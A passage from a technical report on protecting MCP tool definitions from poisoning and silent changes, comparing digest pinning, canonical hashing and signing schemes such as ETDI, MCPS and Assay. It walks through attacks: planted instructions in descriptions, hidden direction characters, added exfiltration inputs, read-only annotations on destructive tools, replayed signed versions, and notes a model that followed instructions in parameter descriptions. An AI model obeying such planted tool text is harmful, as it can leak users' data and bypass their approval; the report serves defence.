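The check has to come before the model reads the new list, or it would be too late to stop an attack like the WhatsApp one.

| What the server sends later | Digest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same definition with `description` before `name` | D₀ | Accepted |
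| "Add both numbers." in place of "Add two numbers." | D₁, which differs from D₀ | Blocked, or the user is asked |
| The required inputs listed as `b`, `a` | D₂, which differs from D₀ | The same, although the rule means what it did before |

The last row is a false alarm. JCS sorts keys but leaves lists in their original order, because in many lists the order matters.

A digest doesn't show what changed or how much. A client that stores only D₀ can warn the user that something changed, but it also needs a copy of T₀ to show the old and new wording side by side.

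Several projects have settled on JCS (RFC 8785) with SHA-256. Assay's *PLAN P56B TOOL DEFINITION DIGEST BINDING 2026q2* (2026), a design for a toolkit that includes an MCP proxy, uses both, and an internet-standards draft by Sharif also specifies JCS for tool definitions. Assay's code stores the name of the hash function, the canonical form and the source of the definition alongside each digest. Two programs that hash different fields would get different digests for the same tool, and without such a record nobody could tell whether the tool had changed.

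### What the hash has to cover

The simplest policy is to hash what the approval screen showed the user, typically the tool's name and description. But a server can then change the input schema, the title and the annotations without changing the hash.

jkelly-dev1, in *hardened-mcp-server*, tested how much such a narrow pin misses. The developer wrote eight harmful changes and three harmless ones for a set of five tools, then tried 20 ways of computing the digest. A digest of the name and description, with spacing and unusual characters tidied up first, caught one harmful change out of eight.

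| Fields in the digest | Harmful changes caught, text as received | False alarms | Harmful changes caught, text tidied | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Name and description | 2 of 8 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Every field in MCP's tool format | 6 of 8 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Everything the server sent | 7 of 8 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 3 |

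In all the versions in this table, the program also sorted the keys and replaced references within a schema with the text they point to. These two steps did not reduce the number of harmful changes detected. Without them, a digest of everything the server sent still caught seven harmful changes, but all three harmless ones also set off an alarm.

Most of the changes that the narrow pin missed were in fields an approval screen doesn't usually show. One change used the feature added in July 2026 to mark an input called `export_token` for copying into a web request's header, where every proxy on the way to the server could read it. The description didn't change. Other changes added a `callback_url` input with an outside address as its default, marked a destructive tool as read-only, replaced a tool's display title, and put an instruction in a field that MCP doesn't define.

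This is a personal learning project whose author chose all eleven changes, so one in eight doesn't estimate what share of real attacks a narrow pin would catch. But the reason for the misses applies to any narrow pin, because a digest can't reflect a field that wasn't hashed.

A missed change matters less if it has no effect on the model. jkelly-dev1 also tested for effects, with 120 calls to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Most of the changes made no measurable difference to either model. The misleading title did not lead them to call the wrong tool, and the planted instruction did not alter which tool they called. Only the wider input schema changed their behavior. Claude refused all six requests, and a follow-up test showed that the suspicious default address was the cause. GPT called the tool all six times and included a ticket number that the approved schema had no field for, but it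 never filled in `callback_url`.

Six trials per case are too few to reveal a small effect, and the tests didn't include Gemini, which always followed instructions in parameter descriptions in the WebMCP tests. Still, jkelly-dev1 concludes that changes to these fields mostly deceive the person running the agent. The header marker doesn't depend on the model, because the client copies the token itself.

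#### Tidying the text first

Tidying means removing invisible characters, collapsing runs of spaces and replacing variant forms of letters with standard ones. In the test, it prevented a false alarm over a paragraph in which only the spacing had changed. It also hid an attack that inserted invisible characters controlling the direction of text. These characters make a description appear on screen in a different order from the one the model reads, so anyone asked to approve it again would be reviewing the wrong text. Invisible characters never worked on the models in the cross-framework study, but this attack targets the human reviewer.

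Catching changes to the text inside strings seems worth an occasional unnecessary prompt. RFC 8785 leaves that text as it is, so a client that follows it won't erase those changes before hashing.

#### Hashing what the model will read

The official Python kit discards unrecognized top-level fields before passing a definition to the client's code. A hash computed from the kit's output therefore doesn't cover an instruction planted in such a field. This is harmless if the host builds the model's prompt from the same output, because the model never receives the instruction either. It becomes dangerous if the host hashes one version of a definition and gives the model another.

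Model providers handle extra fields differently too. Anthropic's API returned an error when jkelly-dev1 included a title or annotations in a tool definition, while OpenAI's accepted an unknown field without indicating whether the model would see it.

Many existing tools hash less than the full definition. Aperion Shield, a security proxy, and *mcpseal*, a command-line tool from the developer confuseddude, hash the name, description and input schema. They should catch the header marker and the new input, but not a changed title or annotation. That gap matters on a host such as Visual Studio Code, where a new read-only hint can switch off a confirmation prompt. According to its page *MCP*, the library ai-tool-guard hashes only the name and schema, so it would apparently miss the rewritten description in the WhatsApp demonstration. The Rust library *hunt-scan 0.2.5* hashes the full definition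 because, according to a comment in its code, a narrower hash would miss changes in what a tool can do.

### Changes that a tool's own digest can't catch

A client that checks only tools with stored digests would let a newly added tool through. The documentation page *Tool Definition Pinning*, for an MCP adapter, classes a tool that appears after the review as drift, and ai-tool-guard does the same. hunt-scan instead sorts all of a server's definitions and computes one digest for the whole set. Adding or removing any tool then changes the digest, but so does fixing a typo, and the digest doesn't show which tool to block. Storing one digest per tool, along with a list of the approved names, lets the client identify which tool was added, removed or changed.

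A digest of the whole tool list can fail when the list varies with the caller's authorization, even if nothing has changed. Suppose an administrator approves a server using an account that can delete records. Other staff receive a list without the deletion tool, so the digest would fail for all of them. Digests for individual tools avoid this if a tool has the same definition in every list. But MCP apparently allows a server to describe `add` differently to different callers, in which case a pin made with one account would fail with another.

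The client could store a separate pin for each account or level of access. This would prevent the false alarms, but the client would then accept definitions that differ between accounts or levels of access. A company that compared the digests from its employees' clients would notice if one person was getting different text. It would then have to find out whether the difference was legitimate.

Servers can also send the model general instructions for using their tools. Tool definitions don't include these instructions, so a client has to pin them separately. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) introduced mcp-context-protector, a security wrapper that blocks the entire server if its instructions change. A client should treat ready-made prompts the same way, since Pillar Security captured such prompts changing on the live `productivity-suite` server.

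New instructions can also arrive in a tool's results. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026) describes a legitimate server that does this on purpose. Its operators found that most clients ignored notifications about changed tools, so the server detects a client with outdated definitions and includes an update in its response to the next call. When only the guidance on using a tool has changed, the model adopts the new guidance and "the user never knows". This is a practical fix for stale definitions, but it also delivers unapproved instructions while every pinned digest still matches.

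#### References to outside documents

A JSON schema can use the keyword `$ref` to point to a definition elsewhere. If the reference points to another part of the same schema, the client can replace it with that definition before hashing. If it points to a web address, whoever controls that address can change which inputs the tool accepts without changing the text of the tool's definition.

In jkelly-dev1's test, only one harmful change went undetected by all 20 digests. The definition of a tool called `attach_file` referred to an outside document, and somebody then edited that document. Every digest still matched, as it should have, because the definition itself had not changed.

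A client can refuse to approve any definition with an outside reference, or it can fetch the referenced document and pin that too. Refusing is simpler, but it also rejects definitions from legitimate servers that share schemas this way. Fetching works only if the client validates inputs against its pinned copy, and the document may contain further references.

### Matching a pin to a server

The client also has to link each stored digest to the right server. In another of jkelly-dev1's tests, a second server used the same name as an approved one and offered an exact copy of its tool. The client treated the second server as already approved when it stored digests under the names that servers give themselves, but as new and unapproved when it stored them under the command that launched each server.

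For a remote server, the web address can take the place of the launch command, but neither identifies the code that runs. A launch command gives a program's location on disk, and an update can replace that program without changing the command.

### How often to check

A pin detects a change only when the client fetches the tool list. Since July 2026, the server has suggested through `ttlMs` how long a client can wait before fetching the list again. jkelly-dev1 simulated twelve tool calls, 30 seconds apart, to a server that had set `ttlMs` to five minutes and changed a tool soon after gaining approval.

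| When the client fetched the list | Fetches | Calls made before it noticed the change | Time until it noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After `ttlMs` expired | 2 | 9 | 300 seconds |
| At least every 60 seconds | 6 | 1 | 60 seconds |
| Before every call | 12 | 0 | 30 seconds |

During those nine calls the model still had the approved definition, but the server might already have been handling them differently, as in the earlier payment example.

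The official Python kit limits `ttlMs` to 24 hours, so a server can still postpone the check by a day. A client can set a shorter limit. Fetching the list before every call is safest, but it adds a request to each call and could be slow for a server with hundreds of tools.

### Two pinning tools

Invariant Labs released MCP-Scan in April 2025, days after its WhatsApp demonstration. The program finds the MCP servers in a user's configuration files, connects to them and retrieves their tool descriptions. It looks for hostile text and hashes each tool so that a later scan can detect a change (Invariant Labs, *Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025).

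MCP-Scan's main mode reports changes but doesn't block them. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* classifies a changed description as a warning (W003), a lower category than a prompt injection. Invariant Labs' *MCP-Scan* describes the scan as a static check that runs only when the user starts it. A server could therefore change a description on Monday and restore it on Wednesday, and a user who scans every Friday would get no warning. The scanner also makes its own connection to the server, so a malicious server that recognized the scanner could send it the old description while sending the agent a new one.

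The program has a separate proxy mode that monitors live traffic between agents and servers. The *mcp-scan* documentation for version 0.4.2 lists detection of changed tools as a feature without assigning it to the scan or the proxy, but it mentions rug pulls only when describing the scan.

Snyk now publishes the scanner as Agent Scan. By May 2026 its documentation no longer mentioned pinning or the command for approving a tool by its hash. The current version may still pin tools, but users can't rely on that from the documentation.

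mcp-context-protector works differently because it sits between the host and the server. The host connects to the wrapper as if it were an ordinary MCP server, and the wrapper passes messages on. According to Trail of Bits, it starts by blocking everything a new server offers, including the tool descriptions. The user then opens a separate command-line program, reads the server's instructions, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions, and decides whether to approve them. That program makes hidden terminal control characters visible, which guards against text that displays misleadingly.

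If a tool's description or parameters later change, or if the server adds a new tool, the wrapper withholds that tool from the host. The remaining tools keep working unless the server's general instructions have changed. The wrapper checks the text on its way to the model, so the server can't show the wrapper one definition and the model another.

According to its manual, Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector* wrapper saves the whole approved configuration and compares it with the new one directly. It ignores the order of tools and parameters, much as a canonical form would. It identifies a server by its web address or launch command, so a server whose command changes even trivially counts as new and needs approval.

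Some gaps remain. The manual lists only instructions, descriptions and input schemas as compared, so a changed title or annotation would apparently pass. The wrapper accepts any previously approved configuration, which suggests that a server could go back to an older version without a prompt, even if the user had approved the newer one because it fixed a fault. The wrapper checks when it connects and when it receives a list-changed notification, so if a server changes its tools mid-session without sending one, the wrapper may not notice until the next connection.

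### Who makes the first approval

The simplest way to start pinning is trust on first use, in which the client accepts whatever it receives first and compares everything later with that. SSH programs do this with the keys that identify remote computers, saving a key on the first connection and warning the user if a different one appears later.

Aperion Shield automatically pins every tool on the first list it receives. The approach in mcp-context-protector is also called trust on first use, but it is much stricter because the user must read and approve the definitions. With automatic pinning, nobody may ever have read the pinned text.

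Instead of pinning definitions automatically, an organization can have an administrator approve each one before anyone uses it. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design decision for a product that controls agents' access to MCP servers, adopts this method and rejects automatic pinning as a security risk. Each new digest, or hash of a definition, stays "pending" until an administrator approves or rejects it. Each organization can decide whether a mismatch with the approved digest blocks the tool, produces a warning or is only logged.

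| | Automatic trust on first use | Administrator approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the first definition | Possibly nobody | The administrator |
| Work before a new tool is usable | None | A review |
| If the server is already malicious | The client pins the hostile text | The administrator may catch it |
| If the server sends different text to different callers | Each client pins what it receives | Mismatch for anyone who receives different text |

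Neither method makes a definition safe if it was poisoned at the start. The hash of a hostile description will match at every later check as long as the supplier doesn't change the text. In jkelly-dev1's words, a pin proves that a definition is "UNCHANGED" but never that it is "SAFE". An administrator's review only improves the chance of catching a poisoned definition.

Pinning can interfere with a repair. If a company finds that its definitions were poisoned and restores the original wording, every client that pinned the poisoned version will block the correction or prompt the user to approve it. A client that had pinned the original version would accept the restored text without a prompt.

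For these reasons, several of the tools combine pinning with a separate check of the first definition. mcp-context-protector can run the text through LlamaFirewall, a prompt injection detector from Meta, while the user reviews it. Such detectors miss some attacks and flag some harmless text, as the scanner in the cross-framework study did, and jkelly-dev1 argues for reporting their results separately from the result of the pin. A single "passed" would not show which part of the result came from an exact comparison and which from a detector's guess.

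After the first approval, the reviewer has to make another decision each time a tool definition doesn't match its pinned hash. Trail of Bits warns that users who get frequent prompts may start to miss signs of an attack or stop using the wrapper, so the value of pinning depends partly on how often definitions change for legitimate reasons.

### Where pins are stored

Anyone who can rewrite the stored digest can make a changed definition look approved. The available tools keep their records in quite different places:

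| Tool | Location of the record | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Scan | `~/.mcp-scan` on the user's machine | The user, and programs running with the user's permissions |
| Trail of Bits' mcp-context-protector | `~/.mcp-context-protector/servers.json` | The same |
| Aperion Shield | One file per server, under `~/.aperion-shield/pins/` | The same |
| *mcpseal* | `.mcp-lock.json`, in the software project's own files | Anyone who can change the project |
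| MCP Hangar | A central service, with a record of approvals | The organization's administrators |

Hash records stored in the user's home directory are the most exposed. A local MCP server normally runs with the user's permissions, so unless the host sandboxes it, it can edit the hashes used to detect changes to its tools. An agent with general file access could do the same if another tool's description led it to. Storing the records under a separate account would prevent both, but would make installation more complicated.

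When the pins are kept in a shared project, colleagues can see a changed digest as they review other changes to the code. mcpseal's file resembles the lockfiles that record the exact versions of the packages a program uses. The file also has the weakness behind the Cursor flaw, since a colleague with write access, or an attacker using that colleague's account, could replace a server's digest along with its configuration. Reviewers could see that the digest had changed, but they couldn't tell from it how the wording of the tool definitions had changed.

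Programs on an employee's machine cannot alter a central record. However, one mistaken approval in that record applies to everyone in the organization, as would an approval by an attacker who gained access to an administrator's account.

### Digests published by the server

In all the methods so far, the client or a reviewer's software can compute the digest, so MCP doesn't have to change. According to MCP Hangar, SEP-1766 ("Digest-Pinned Tool Versioning") would change MCP to require every server to publish a SHA-256 digest for each of its tools, which clients could use to detect changes and to tie an approval to a particular version.

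A digest from the server is not independent evidence, because the server also supplies the definition. Suppose a user has approved T₀, the honest definition of `add`, and the server replaces it with a poisoned definition, T₁. The server can also publish the matching digest, D₁. A client that has stored D₀, the digest of T₀, will detect the change, but it would have detected it by computing the new digest itself.

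The server can also send the poisoned definition T₁ while still publishing the old digest D₀. A client that only compares the published digest with the stored one will then accept T₁. To detect the change, the client has to compute SHA-256(C(T₁)) itself and find that the result differs from D₀. The client therefore has to compute the digest in both cases, and once it has, the published digest doesn't help it detect a change.

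MCP Hangar's own plan may be open to this trick. Under the plan, a program extracts the digest from the server's tool list and compares it with a list of approved digests. The plan includes code for computing digests locally, but assigns it to installations that run without the company's central service. Unless the program also recomputes each digest, a malicious server could pass the check by repeating an old one.

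Published digests would still have some uses:

- Every client and reviewer would need the same canonical form and the same fields, so they could compare digests directly. At present, mcpseal and hunt-scan would compute different values for the same unchanged tool.
- An independent reviewer could publish the digest of the definition it examined, and users could check that their server was sending the same text.
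- If a gateway accidentally altered a description on its way to the client, the text would no longer match the server's digest. A malicious gateway could replace both.

With a further change to the protocol, a client could also send the digest with each call. An honest server could then refuse a call based on an outdated definition, which would prevent the $5,000 payment in the earlier example. Proving who issued a definition would still require a signature.

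MCP Hangar lets administrators choose whether to block servers that publish no digest, warn about them or allow them with reduced assurance. Blocking is optional because making it mandatory would break compatibility with existing servers.

#### The status of SEP-1766

SEP-1766 is not part of MCP. In March 2026, MCProspero called it an active proposal, and on 1 May MCP Hangar described it as open and unmerged. MCP Hangar decided to build support for it anyway, partly because customers were already asking for such checks and partly to get ahead of competitors. The company thought outright rejection was unlikely, but it is not a neutral judge because it wants its own product to become the standard.

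The Model Context Protocol's public index, *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, listed 32 final and 4 accepted proposals in mid-May 2026. None of them covered digests or signatures for tool definitions. No final or accepted proposal covered them on 28 November either, by which time the index had several new entries.

Every proposal on the index is either accepted or final, so SEP-1766's absence doesn't mean that the maintainers rejected it. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal needs a sponsor, which is a working group or, in exceptional cases, the core maintainers. If it has no sponsor after 180 days, the maintainers mark it dormant and close it, but its supporters can revive it by finding one. Judging by its number, SEP-1766 dates from around early November 2025, so without a sponsor it would have reached the 180-day limit in about May 2026.

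A related proposal, SEP-1763, would instead standardize programs that inspect or alter MCP messages between client and server. Such a program could also check digests. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-005*, the proposal's supporters closed it and continued the work in a new one, which was still open when that document was written.

To become part of the protocol, SEP-1766 or a successor would need a working prototype, the core maintainers' approval and an automated test of whether software follows the new rules. Existing pinning tools could help with the prototype, but the prototype's designers would first have to agree on which fields to hash.

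## Signing tool definitions

A digest shows whether a tool definition has changed, but anyone can compute one, so it can't show who wrote the text. A digital signature can link the text to its publisher, the person or company that issues the definition. A client can then detect a definition that somebody else wrote or altered, but it can't tell whether the publisher is honest.

### How a signature works

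The publisher first generates two matching keys. The private key stays secret, and the public key goes to anyone who wants to check signatures. To sign a definition T, the publisher puts it in canonical form, C(T), as for a digest, and computes a signature σ from that text and the private key:

```
σ = Sign(private key, C(T))
```

The client receives T and σ, puts T in canonical form itself and runs the matching check:

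```
Verify(public key, C(T), σ) = true or false
```

The result is false if a single character of the signed text has changed or if σ came from a different private key. In practice, nobody without the private key can produce a signature that passes.

A signature covers only the signed text, called the payload. If the payload leaves out annotations, someone can set `readOnlyHint` to true without invalidating the signature, just as they could with a pin that omits them.

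The check also shows only that the holder of some private key signed the text. An attacker can generate a key pair, claim to be a well-known company and put a valid signature on a poisoned definition. The client therefore needs separate evidence that a public key belongs to a particular publisher. The host's developers can ship a list of publishers' keys with the application, or an administrator can put the keys in a file. With many publishers, it is easier to rely on an authority that issues certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a certain name or web address. Web browsers identify sites this way.

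Signatures help in two situations where pinning is weak. A client that relies on pinning accepts whatever definition it receives on first contact, but a signature can show that the definition came from a publisher the client already knows. When a definition later changes, pinning produces the same mismatch whether the publisher corrected it or an intruder rewrote it. A signature lets the client tell the two apart, provided the intruder doesn't have the signing key.

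### ETDI from publication to call

Bhatt and colleagues proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), in which publishers sign their tool definitions. Besides MCP's usual fields, each definition includes a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs, such as internet access. It can also include a digest of the tool's API contract, which formally describes the requests that the software behind the tool accepts. A single signature covers all of this.

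The client checks the definition's signature before showing the tool to the user or the model. If the signature is missing or invalid, the client can hide the tool, display a warning or block it. If the signature is valid, the host asks the user to approve the tool and its permissions, and the client stores the version, the permissions and a digest of the definition.

To change a tool, the publisher issues a new version with a new signature, and the client requests the user's approval again. The signed definition includes the tool's permissions, so adding access to the user's contacts also requires new approval.

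The proposal is inconsistent about which changes require a new version. One passage requires it for any change to the definition, including its descriptive text, but the security analysis mentions only changes to "security-relevant aspects", such as permissions and schemas. A publisher who followed the narrower rule could rewrite a description without changing the version number, and most tool poisoning happens in descriptions. The sample client code would still prompt the user about the rewritten description because it compares a digest of the whole definition.

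#### Identity through OAuth

A fuller version of ETDI establishes the publisher's identity through OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account. An identity provider, such as a company's login service, issues a signed token that names the tool, its version and its permissions. The client accepts tokens only from identity providers it trusts, so it doesn't need to store every publisher's key, but it depends on the identity provider to check who each publisher is. Each token belongs to one version of the tool, so an update needs a new token as well as a new approval.

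#### Policy checks before a call

Bhatt and colleagues also propose that the host or server send a request to a policy engine before each call. A policy engine is software that allows or denies actions according to written rules. The request includes the tool's verified identity, the action, the file or other resource involved, and details such as the time and the user's department. For example, a company could let a document scanner read ordinary files but not its unpublished annual report.

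These rules matter most if the publisher is dishonest, because they still apply after the user has approved the tool. They work only if every action goes through the engine, so Bhatt and colleagues want the components involved to be certified or audited. The rules can't control what a remote operator's code does with data it has already received.

Another set of rules covers chains of tools that call one another, and could, for example, stop a low-privilege tool from using a more powerful one. These rules would probably not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the malicious tool never ran. A rule limiting which phone numbers the messaging tool could contact would have been more likely to stop it.

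Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that ETDI is feasible, but they did not test it against attacks, time the extra checks or study how users respond to the prompts. Their conclusion that it "effectively mitigates" tool poisoning and rug pulls is therefore based only on its design.

### The MCPS draft

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a broader security layer that signs tool definitions and every message between client and server. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, and it has not been adopted as a standard. The IETF's record of the first version, from March 2026, shows no publication route and no consensus behind it. The latest version, dated 21 August 2026, expires on 22 February 2027. Its front page lists "Standards Track" as the intended status, but that is Sharif's aim rather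 than a decision by the IETF.

Under MCPS, a publisher has an "Agent Passport", a certificate that ties a public key to a web address. A Trust Authority, which any organization may run, signs the passport. The draft defines trust levels from 0 to 4. A self-signed passport always counts as level 0, which is equivalent to no verification. Tool signatures become compulsory only at level 3, which also requires the authority to have checked that the passport holder controls the web address. Level 4 adds a security audit and live checks for revoked passports.

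The tool signature covers the name, description, input schema and, if the author supplies one, the author's web address. The draft's abstract calls this the full tool object, but the signature leaves out the title, annotations and output schema. A server could therefore mark a destructive tool as read-only without invalidating the tool signature. The message signature would reveal a change made in transit, but not one made by the server.

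The client also stores a digest of each signed tool and compares it on later connections. If the digest changes, the client can ask the user, reject the tool or accept the new version. By default, it should ask the user at levels 1 and 2 and reject the tool at levels 3 and 4.

This comparison has the same weakness as relying on a digest that the server publishes under SEP-1766. Sharif has the client compare the digest it receives with the stored one, but the listed steps don't include recomputing the digest. The signature doesn't cover the digest field, so a malicious publisher could sign a new definition and attach the old digest.

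The August draft is also incompatible with the current version of MCP. In the draft, the client and server announce their support for MCPS in the opening handshake, which MCP's July 2026 revision removed. MCPS would need a different way to negotiate support.

### The Assay signing format

The Assay toolkit has a much smaller scheme, set out in the draft *Tool Signing Specification v1* (January 2026). It adds a signature field, `x-assay-sig`, to a tool definition. The signature covers everything else in the definition, including the title and annotations if the server sends them.

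Before signing, the software puts a label for the document type in front of the text, along with the length of each part. This prevents anyone from reusing a signature that the same key made for a different kind of document. The specification gives the label's length as 35 bytes in one place and 38 in another. The correct length is 35, and software that used 38 would produce signatures that other programs reject.

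The client keeps a policy file listing the keys it trusts, each identified by a digest of the public key. The client can check a signature offline. A definition may include its own public key, but this option is meant for testing, since an attacker could include a key too.

The official Python kit drops unrecognized top-level fields, presumably including `x-assay-sig`. A client built on it would therefore have to check the signature before the kit processes the definition, perhaps in a proxy.

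| | ETDI | MCPS | Assay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signature covers | The whole definition, with its version and permissions | Name, description, input schema and the author's web address | The whole definition except the signature field |
| Who holds the private key | The publisher; with OAuth, the identity provider holds the key for tokens | The tool's author; a Trust Authority holds the key for passports | Whoever signs the definition, such as a company's build system |
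| How the client learns the public key | From the host, a key registry or a certificate; with OAuth, it relies on a trusted identity provider | From the author's passport, which it checks against a Trust Authority's key | From a local policy file |
| What happens when a definition changes | The client asks the user to approve it | The client asks, rejects or accepts, depending on its settings | The client accepts any version signed with a trusted key |

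### An impostor server

Bhatt and colleagues describe an attacker who offers a copy of a tool called "SecureDocs Scanner", claims it comes from the company TrustedSoft, and uses it to steal every document it scans. If the attacker writes a new definition and signs it with their own key, the signature won't verify against TrustedSoft's public key, and the client can reject the tool.

But the attacker can copy TrustedSoft's signed definition in full. The signature is still valid because the text hasn't changed, and the user's documents go to the attacker's server. Copying a signature is easy, so Bhatt and colleagues' conclusion that signatures make simple impersonation computationally infeasible holds only when the attacker has to forge one.

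To prevent this, the signed text has to include the address of the server that may offer the tool. ETDI's list of signed fields doesn't include an address, and Assay's format doesn't require one. MCPS has an optional field for the author's web address, and clients are advised, but not required, to compare it with the address they connected to.

### Alteration in transit

Encryption already protects most web connections between a client and a server. A signature is more useful when a company's gateway sits between them and decrypts the messages. If someone who controls the gateway rewrites a tool's description, all three schemes can detect the change.

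The attacker could instead delete the signature. An ETDI client would flag the tool as unverified and follow its policy. The attack would succeed against Assay unless the policy file requires signatures, because Assay otherwise accepts unsigned tools.

To guard against attempts to weaken its settings, MCPS has the client and server sign a record of their opening handshake. But an attacker can remove every mention of MCPS from the handshake, so that each side treats the other as not supporting it and neither requires a signed record. The client is protected only if its owner has set a minimum trust level above 0.

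### A stolen key

A thief with the publisher's private key can sign any definition, and the signature will pass verification until clients stop accepting the key. The thief also needs a way to deliver the definition, such as control of the publisher's server.

With MCPS, it is important to use separate keys for signing messages and tool definitions. A server has to sign every message, so it needs constant access to a private key. If the publisher uses the same key for tool definitions, someone who breaks into the server may be able to sign new definitions. With a separate key stored elsewhere, the intruder could send only definitions that the publisher had already signed.

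A stored digest still helps if the signing key is stolen, because a client that asks the user to approve every change will also ask about changes the thief makes. The prompt will show the right publisher, though, so the user has little reason to be suspicious.

### A malicious update from the real publisher

Suppose the publisher of `add` signs an honest definition, T₀, and the user approves it. Months later, the publisher signs T₁, which tells the model to copy private files into an extra input. The client would get these results:

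```
Verify(public key, C(T₀), σ₀) = true
Verify(public key, C(T₁), σ₁) = true
SHA-256(C(T₁)) ≠ SHA-256(C(T₀))
```

Both signatures pass because the publisher used the right key each time. The check uses only the current text, its signature and the public key, not the definition the user approved. The change appears only in the last line, where the client compares the new definition with its record of the old one.

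ETDI would therefore stop and prompt the user. MCPS would prompt the user or reject the tool by default, provided the client computed the digest itself. Assay's signature check would accept T₁ without a warning, so a client using it would need a separate pin.

Asking the user for approval again doesn't ensure that they will spot the attack. A prompt that displays a verified publisher's name might even make people less careful. Sharif warns developers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe.

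The signature makes it easier to hold the publisher responsible. Anyone who saved T₁ and its signature can show that the publisher's key signed it, so the publisher's main defense would be to claim that the key was stolen. It is harder to prove when the publisher signed it, because MCPS and Assay both leave the signing date outside the signed text.

Assay's format doesn't require the signer to be the tool's author, so a company could have its own reviewer sign definitions and configure its clients to trust only those. The clients would then reject the malicious update, even with the publisher's valid signature, unless the reviewer had approved it by mistake. For a tool on someone else's server, the company would also need a gateway to attach the reviewer's signature.

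### Replaying an old signed version

A signature on an old definition stays valid when the publisher releases a new one. Suppose version 1.0 of a file tool has a badly worded description that leads models to overwrite files, and the publisher corrects it in version 2.0. Someone who controls the server but doesn't have the private key could send version 1.0 again, and its original signature would still pass verification.

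| Scheme | Client that has approved version 2.0 | Client that has never seen the tool |
|---|---|---|
| ETDI | Logs a warning, then follows its policy on older versions | Asks the user to approve version 1.0 |
| MCPS | Detects a change, then asks, rejects or accepts | Stores version 1.0 as the trusted version |
| Assay | Accepts version 1.0 | Accepts version 1.0 |

MCPS prevents an attacker from replaying a whole message. Each message contains a timestamp and a random value that the recipient accepts only once. By default, the timestamp must be no more than five minutes old, with an extra minute allowed for inaccurate clocks. But a server can put an old tool definition into a new message. MCPS doesn't sign a version number for the tool, so the client can tell that two definitions differ but not which is newer.

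The Assay specification states that it has no replay protection. It suggests adding a one-time value or using a transparency log, which is a public record of signatures designed so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

ETDI's signed version numbers are a better basis for a defence. A client that has seen version 2.0 can refuse version 1.0. This shouldn't inconvenience an honest publisher much, because if version 2.0 turns out to be faulty, the publisher can release the old text again as version 2.1.

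A client that has never seen the tool has no earlier version to compare with the one it receives. A signed expiry date would limit how long an attacker could offer it an outdated definition, but the publisher would have to keep re-signing definitions that hadn't changed.

### Replacing and revoking keys

Publishers need to replace their keys from time to time, and immediately after a theft. For a routine replacement under MCPS, the publisher generates a new key pair and gets a new passport. Clients can accept both the old and new passports for a while, so the publisher doesn't have to update every server at once. The Trust Authority revokes the old passport once the new one is in use.

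The publisher also has to sign the existing definitions with the new key. In both ETDI and MCPS, the digest that the client stores depends on the definition and not on the signature. Signing the same text with another key doesn't change the digest, so the client doesn't ask users for approval again.

Recovering from the theft of a private key is harder. The new MCPS passport can contain a digest of the old public key, which Sharif presents as a way for the authority to verify the request. But anyone can compute that digest from the public key, and the thief could also sign a request with the old private key. The authority therefore needs another way to identify the real publisher, such as checking again who controls the web address.

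Clients then have to learn that the old key is no longer valid. An authority that issues level 4 passports must publish a signed list of revoked passports or answer queries about individual ones. Clients get the address for these checks from the authority or from their own settings, because a malicious server could supply a false one. They refresh the list every five minutes by default. At level 4, a client that can't reach the authority and has no recent answer must reject the passport. This is safe, but a long outage at one authority could disable every tool that depends on it.

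Revocation checks are optional at levels 1 to 3. Without them, a client could keep accepting a stolen key until the passport expires. The passports in the draft's example last about six months.

Revoking a passport also invalidates the legitimate definitions signed with the same key, so the publisher has to sign them all again. The client can't safely exempt definitions signed before the key was stolen, because the date field is unsigned and a thief could write any date in it.

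ETDI leaves revocation to the OAuth identity provider. Assay's format has no revocation system, so an administrator would have to revoke a key by removing it from every policy file that lists it.

### The problem of unsigned servers

MCP does not include signing, so a client that rejected every unsigned tool probably could not use most existing servers. If the client accepts unsigned tools, an attacker can easily avoid the check by leaving a tool unsigned.

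Sharif cites a scan by TapAuth in which 41% of 518 MCP servers in production had no authentication. The figure doesn't measure signing, but operators who haven't set up authentication are unlikely to start managing signing keys. Bhatt and colleagues also acknowledge that publishers would have extra work managing keys, tokens and permissions. Publishers and clients each have little reason to adopt signatures until the other does.

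A company that runs both its servers and its clients can avoid this problem by requiring signatures on its own tools. Assay's policy file has a setting for this. For public servers, a client could record which ones have signed their tools and later refuse unsigned definitions from them. This would stop an attacker from bypassing the check on those servers by deleting a signature, and servers that had never signed would keep working.

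### Whether Server Cards could carry signatures

MCP Server Cards might seem a natural place to publish signed definitions, since they are public files that describe a remote server to clients before they connect. The Model Context Protocol index lists the proposal for them, SEP-2127, as final on its Extensions Track, which makes the cards an addition to MCP rather than part of its core. According to *MCP server card*, Lumar's guide to checking these files, the proposal became final on 6 October 2026 and the extension reached beta three weeks later.

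Server Cards do not contain tool definitions, and their published format has no signature field. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Server Cards (Experimental Extension)*, written before the proposal became final, a card lists the server's name, version and description, the addresses where clients can reach it, and optional custom metadata. The designers intentionally left out tools, which clients still have to request from the running server. The maintainer dsp-ant (2026) gives the same account in *Add experimental Server Cards support (SEP-2127)*. Lumar's more recent example card contains neither tools nor a signature.

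A publisher could put a public key in the card's custom metadata, but other companies' clients wouldn't be built to look for it. If the card comes from the same website as the server, an intruder who controlled that site could also replace both the key and the tool definitions, so a client would need to have saved the key earlier or obtained it elsewhere.

Other proposals do include signatures. *AI Catalog*, a format for listing MCP servers and other AI software, has an optional section for signatures and proof of identity. An Internet-Draft on the IETF's site describes a signed file that previews a server's tools. *MCP SEP*, an outside proposal, would add a signed history of changes beneath Server Cards. Clients would have to raise an alert if someone reused an entry's identifier with different content. But the signing key would be on the server's own domain, so an intruder who controlled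 the domain could replace the key too.

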